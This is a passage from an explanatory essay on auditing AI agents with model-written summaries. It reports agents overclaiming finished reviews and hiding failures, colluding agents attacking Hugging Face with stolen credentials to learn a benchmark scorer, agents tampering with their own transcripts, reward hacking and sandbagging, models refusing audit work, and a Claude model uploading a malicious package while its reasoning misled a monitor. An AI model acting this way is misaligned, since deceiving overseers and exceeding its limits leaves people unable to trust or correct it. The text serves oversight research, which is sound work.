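Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked how accurate such messages are. They asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files and used the tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. The standard was lenient, since one line unique to a file was enough to count it as opened. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap.

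These errors can change a comparison between models. Claude Sonnet 5 opened every file in 25 of its 100 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 48. GLM-5.3 opened every file in 40 and made the false claim in 31. If the agents also reported a full review whenever they had done one, a writer that trusted the final messages would credit Sonnet 5 with 73 complete reviews and GLM-5.3 with 71, although the tool calls show that GLM-5.3 completed 15 more than Sonnet 5.

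Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the five tasks to demand thoroughness, so agents probably overclaim less often in everyday use. But *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on simple reading, writing and searching tasks with broken tools or missing files, and found that all of them sometimes concealed the failure.

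The remedy is to have the writer judge the agent's work and its final report separately. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines an unfaithful report by two yes-or-no judgements: whether the record supports the claim that the agent completed the task as required, and whether the agent's final report claims or implies that it did. If the first answer is no and the second is yes, the report overstates the work. An agent that used a substitute source and disclosed it can still count as faithful. The definition doesn't require the writer to guess whether the agent meant to deceive.

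### Protections against gaming

The most direct protection is to have someone other than the developer choose the prompts. Anthropic's transfer of Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs is a step toward this, though a developer that runs the tool itself can still decide which scenarios to use and which results to publish. An outside evaluator should also test the version customers will get, as the Llama 4 episode showed.

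Held-out data can help catch drafts that flatter a model by luck. When Ahlqvist and colleagues picked the most realistic of several audit branches, they used one set of real transcripts to choose it and a different set to score it, so that a lucky choice wouldn't inflate the result. An evaluator could likewise test each claim in a summary on new outputs collected after the model's release. This would expose praise that was true only of the original sample, but it wouldn't reveal a fault that the chosen draft had left out.

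To expose omissions, the evaluator needs to publish the transcripts, including those from versions and runs that make the developer look bad. Outsiders can then have a second summary written and see what the first left out. If private customer data prevents full publication, an independent auditor could have access instead.

A fixed writing procedure removes much of the opportunity for selection. The evaluator would specify the writer model, the instructions, the number of outputs and the number of drafts before seeing any results, and publish every draft. Singh and colleagues recommended similar rules for the arena, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of, for example, three private versions at a time. However, a procedure known in advance gives developers a fixed target, which prose summaries were supposed to avoid. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the procedure but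 drawing new prompts for each model, and by publishing the transcripts only after the test, since developers can train on those too.

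## Usefulness to auditors

Even an honest summary that nobody has gamed may not help an auditor. An auditor starts with a question, such as whether a model has a hidden loyalty or what a thousand agents did over a weekend. A summary is useful if it helps the auditor reach more correct findings, or reach them sooner. The volunteers in the report-card study rated the excerpts as informative, but nobody asked them to find anything, so their ratings don't show whether the cards would have helped them do so.

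### A search for planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested usefulness directly by planting one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. There are four models per behaviour because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, show up in almost any conversation. Others are harder to find, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

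An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model. The agent knew that the model had a planted behaviour but not which one. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses. The researchers repeated this 16 times per model with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set.

In one set, the agent could also read summaries from Petri, the tool that stages test conversations. Petri had run each model through 106 standard scenarios three times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the 318 or so conversations, and the agent received its summaries of the 50 that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. The agent could open the full transcript behind any summary.

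| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with chat and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information when users might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% of runs | 30.9% of runs |

The summaries therefore made the agent slightly worse overall. The gap of 4.6 points would be only just statistically significant if all the runs were independent. It is also an average of large gains and losses on just 14 behaviours, so a different set could easily reverse it. The changes on individual behaviours are more informative because they are far too large to be due to chance.

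Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the losses partly to Petri's standard scenarios, which mostly give the model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage and have little to do with most of the planted behaviours. Selecting the 50 most alarming conversations probably made this worse, because a planted behaviour such as politely avoiding helping a hunter is not very bizarre or alarming.

The agents also relied too heavily on what they read. Agents with the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of the runs with summaries, the agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without summaries almost never considered. Even accurate descriptions did not always help. Some of the models had a planted tendency to grow drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and the summaries described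 this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

The scoring was lenient, because a run succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, although the grader was told to reject vague ones. The same rule applied with and without summaries, so it can't explain the gap, but both success rates would be lower under a stricter rule. A real auditor who reported nine false faults alongside a correct one would create a lot of work for the developer. Real auditors also don't know in advance that there is something to find.

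A small model read the summaries in this experiment. The researchers chose an agent over human auditors because people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. A person or a stronger agent might have noticed that the summaries were mostly about sabotage and gone on to test something else.

Other tools helped the same agent a great deal. Three of them raised its success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. With these tools, the agent suggested a topic, a second model wrote up to 100 prompts about it, and the agent received the subject model's raw responses. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the gain largely disappeared on the hardest models. Still, the agent could use these tools to test its own suspicions, whereas the Petri summaries covered questions that someone else had chosen. A fairer trial of summaries would let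 the agent name a suspicion, have Petri test it, and then read the results.

### Investigating a thousand agents

Model-written summaries are most useful when there is too much for anyone to read. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

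METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on an outside inquiry into the attack. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 30 years to read them all. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided.

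They searched the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, selected the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote up how common and how serious the behaviour was. These write-ups are behavioural summaries, although they describe many agents instead of a single model.

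METR calls its analysts "often-unreliable" and describes several mistakes. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face, labelling it as routine diagnostics. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the new analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the submission.

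GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on it. The investigators saw no sign that their analysts had lied to protect other agents, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

The researchers could check some claims well. To test whether their transcripts were complete, they drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and had an analyst look for the action that sent each one. The analyst found 93 of the actions and a likely author for nearly all the remaining messages. To test their reconstructed event times, the researchers hid known times and estimated them from the surrounding ones, with a median error of 12 seconds. When a classifier couldn't reliably separate two kinds of cheating, they merged the categories.

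An earlier version of the message check had exposed a serious gap in the transcripts. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and could identify who wrote only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI later estimated that this set held about 30% of the relevant activity, and supplied a much fuller one. Even a faithful summary of the 285 transcripts could have missed most of the incident.

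The fuller set also revealed that some agents had tampered with their own records. They had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. An earlier sweep for deception had missed this. A sweep aimed at tampering found it in at least 96 transcripts but missed other cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The known cases were small, obvious tests. A more ambitious forgery would be a problem for any summary that cites its sources, because the cited passage would support a false statement.

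Claims about what the agents intended were much harder to check. Short extracts made little sense without the surrounding context, and the analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages themselves. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the final analysis for three of the twelve sweeps.

METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that an inquiry like this would have been impossible in six days without the analysts. The summaries were clearly useful for finding things sooner. Nobody had labelled the transcripts beforehand, so we don't know how much the summaries missed.

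### Measuring what AI auditors miss

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on transcripts that people had already marked. The main dataset came from METR, whose reviewers had labelled agents' work on its benchmarks for misbehaviour. When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditor caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability by doing badly on purpose). The sandbagging was somewhat artificial, because it typically came from models instructed to sabotage the task.

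These are good results, but a 5% error rate produces a great many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. If a share π of transcripts contains misbehaviour, and an auditor flags a share t of those and a share f of the innocent ones, the share of flags that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 80 transcripts correctly and 495 incorrectly. About 14% of its flags will be correct, and it will miss 20 cases. Loosening the threshold to catch those 20 would add more false alarms.

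Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second use works because the errors can be subtracted. If the auditor flags a share q of all transcripts, then

π = (q − f) / (t − f).

In the example, q is 5.75%, and the formula correctly returns 1%, but this depends on knowing the false-alarm rate for the transcripts in question. If that rate were really 4%, the same 575 flags would imply that 2.3% of transcripts contained sandbagging, and if it were 6%, the estimate would fall below zero. The method is much more reliable for common behaviour. When 20% of transcripts contain the behaviour, mistaking a false-alarm rate of 4% for one of 5% changes the estimate by only about one point.

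A more practical obstacle is that some models refuse to review transcripts. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 both refused, although Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked. METR had similar trouble with the cybersecurity filters on GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned them off. Without that kind of help, outside auditors may be unable to get the best models to read the transcripts that most need review.

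### Searches and reviews at Anthropic

AI developers also use models to audit their own records. Claude models broke into real outside systems during several security exercises that had internet access by mistake. Anthropic first looked for such cases with an agent-led search of about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August, while assembling files for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from exercises that also had internet access, and found a fourth incident in those transcripts.

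The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, and no others as severe.

Checking that a search finds known cases is sensible, but four cases can't establish much. If a search finds all of n known cases, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

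m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 53% when n is 4. The search may have done far better than that, but a stronger claim would need more test cases. The staff also knew about these four incidents before they designed the search, so finding them again was easier than finding new ones.

A model's reasoning can also mislead the model reviewing it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and found that it would have missed this incident because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced the monitor that no real harm was taking place. People at Anthropic had made a similar mistake in the company's July report, which suggested that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated.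 After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reading of the evidence had been biased, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

Anthropic has also asked a model to review the company's written conclusions. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it gave a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), Mythos could also read relevant internal Slack discussions, and Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented them or left out important concerns.

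Mythos called the section "a fair summary" but noted that some headline points were milder than the detailed text below them. It added that the authors had worked under time pressure, had not fully explained some results on evaluation awareness, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic printed the review in full and, according to the technology site allthings.how, broadly agreed with it.

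This is a narrower job than writing a behavioural summary, and probably a safer one. Mythos compared the draft with a specific record, and anyone with access to both could check its complaints. But the record consisted largely of the researchers' own views about Opus 4.7, so if they had all overlooked a fault, the draft would still have matched it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related objection to the next model's card, that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

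Auditors will also find it hard to judge how informative Mythos's use of "fair" is without knowing how it would have described an unfair draft. Anthropic could test this by removing a known concern from a copy of the draft and seeing whether Mythos notices.

### Using a summary in an audit

Summaries are most useful in an audit when a person or an experiment will check their claims. Auditors can use them to decide what to read, find possible explanations and locate particular passages. METR had an AI analyst search all its transcripts for anything interesting. Many of the analyst's claims did not hold up, but it also found real conflicts between agents that the investigators might not have looked for.

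A scan by Sheshadri and colleagues was even more clearly useful. They had a model read 11,060 transcripts from an early round of their experiment and flag any odd behaviour that they hadn't planted. The only oddity that proved reproducible was that some models continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message. A narrower check found this in about 20% of the transcripts. The cause was an error in the training data, so the researchers corrected it, retrained the affected models and reran all their experiments. The scan led to some extra sampling to check false leads, but it prevented them from publishing results based on faulty models.

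A summary should not be the only basis for declaring a model safe. If it reports no faults, the model may be harmless, or the writer may have overlooked the evidence, accepted the subject's excuses or never received the relevant transcripts. All three problems occurred in the investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic.

An auditor can test how reliable a finding of no misbehaviour is by hiding known cases in the record and counting how many the writer reports. If the writer reports all of 59 hidden cases, the miss rate would be at most about 5% by the formula above, provided the real cases are no harder to spot.

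A usable summary also has to include enough about how it was produced for the reader to know where it is likely to be wrong. The investigator agent in AuditBench might have done better if its 50 summaries had come with a note such as: "These are the most alarming of 318 conversations, mostly about opportunities for sabotage. They are a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary requests." The note would have given the agent a reason to keep asking its own questions.

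The reader needs to know which model wrote the summary, what it was looking for and which parts of the record it didn't read, as well as the source of the record and how it was sampled. The summary's main claims need counts and links to the original passages, and each serious incident needs its own entry. The writer should also keep a subject's actions separate from its explanations for them. An auditor can judge the explanation if the summary reads "uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, and wrote that it believed this was a simulation". Writing "uploaded a test package in a simulated environment" would present the subject's belief as fact.
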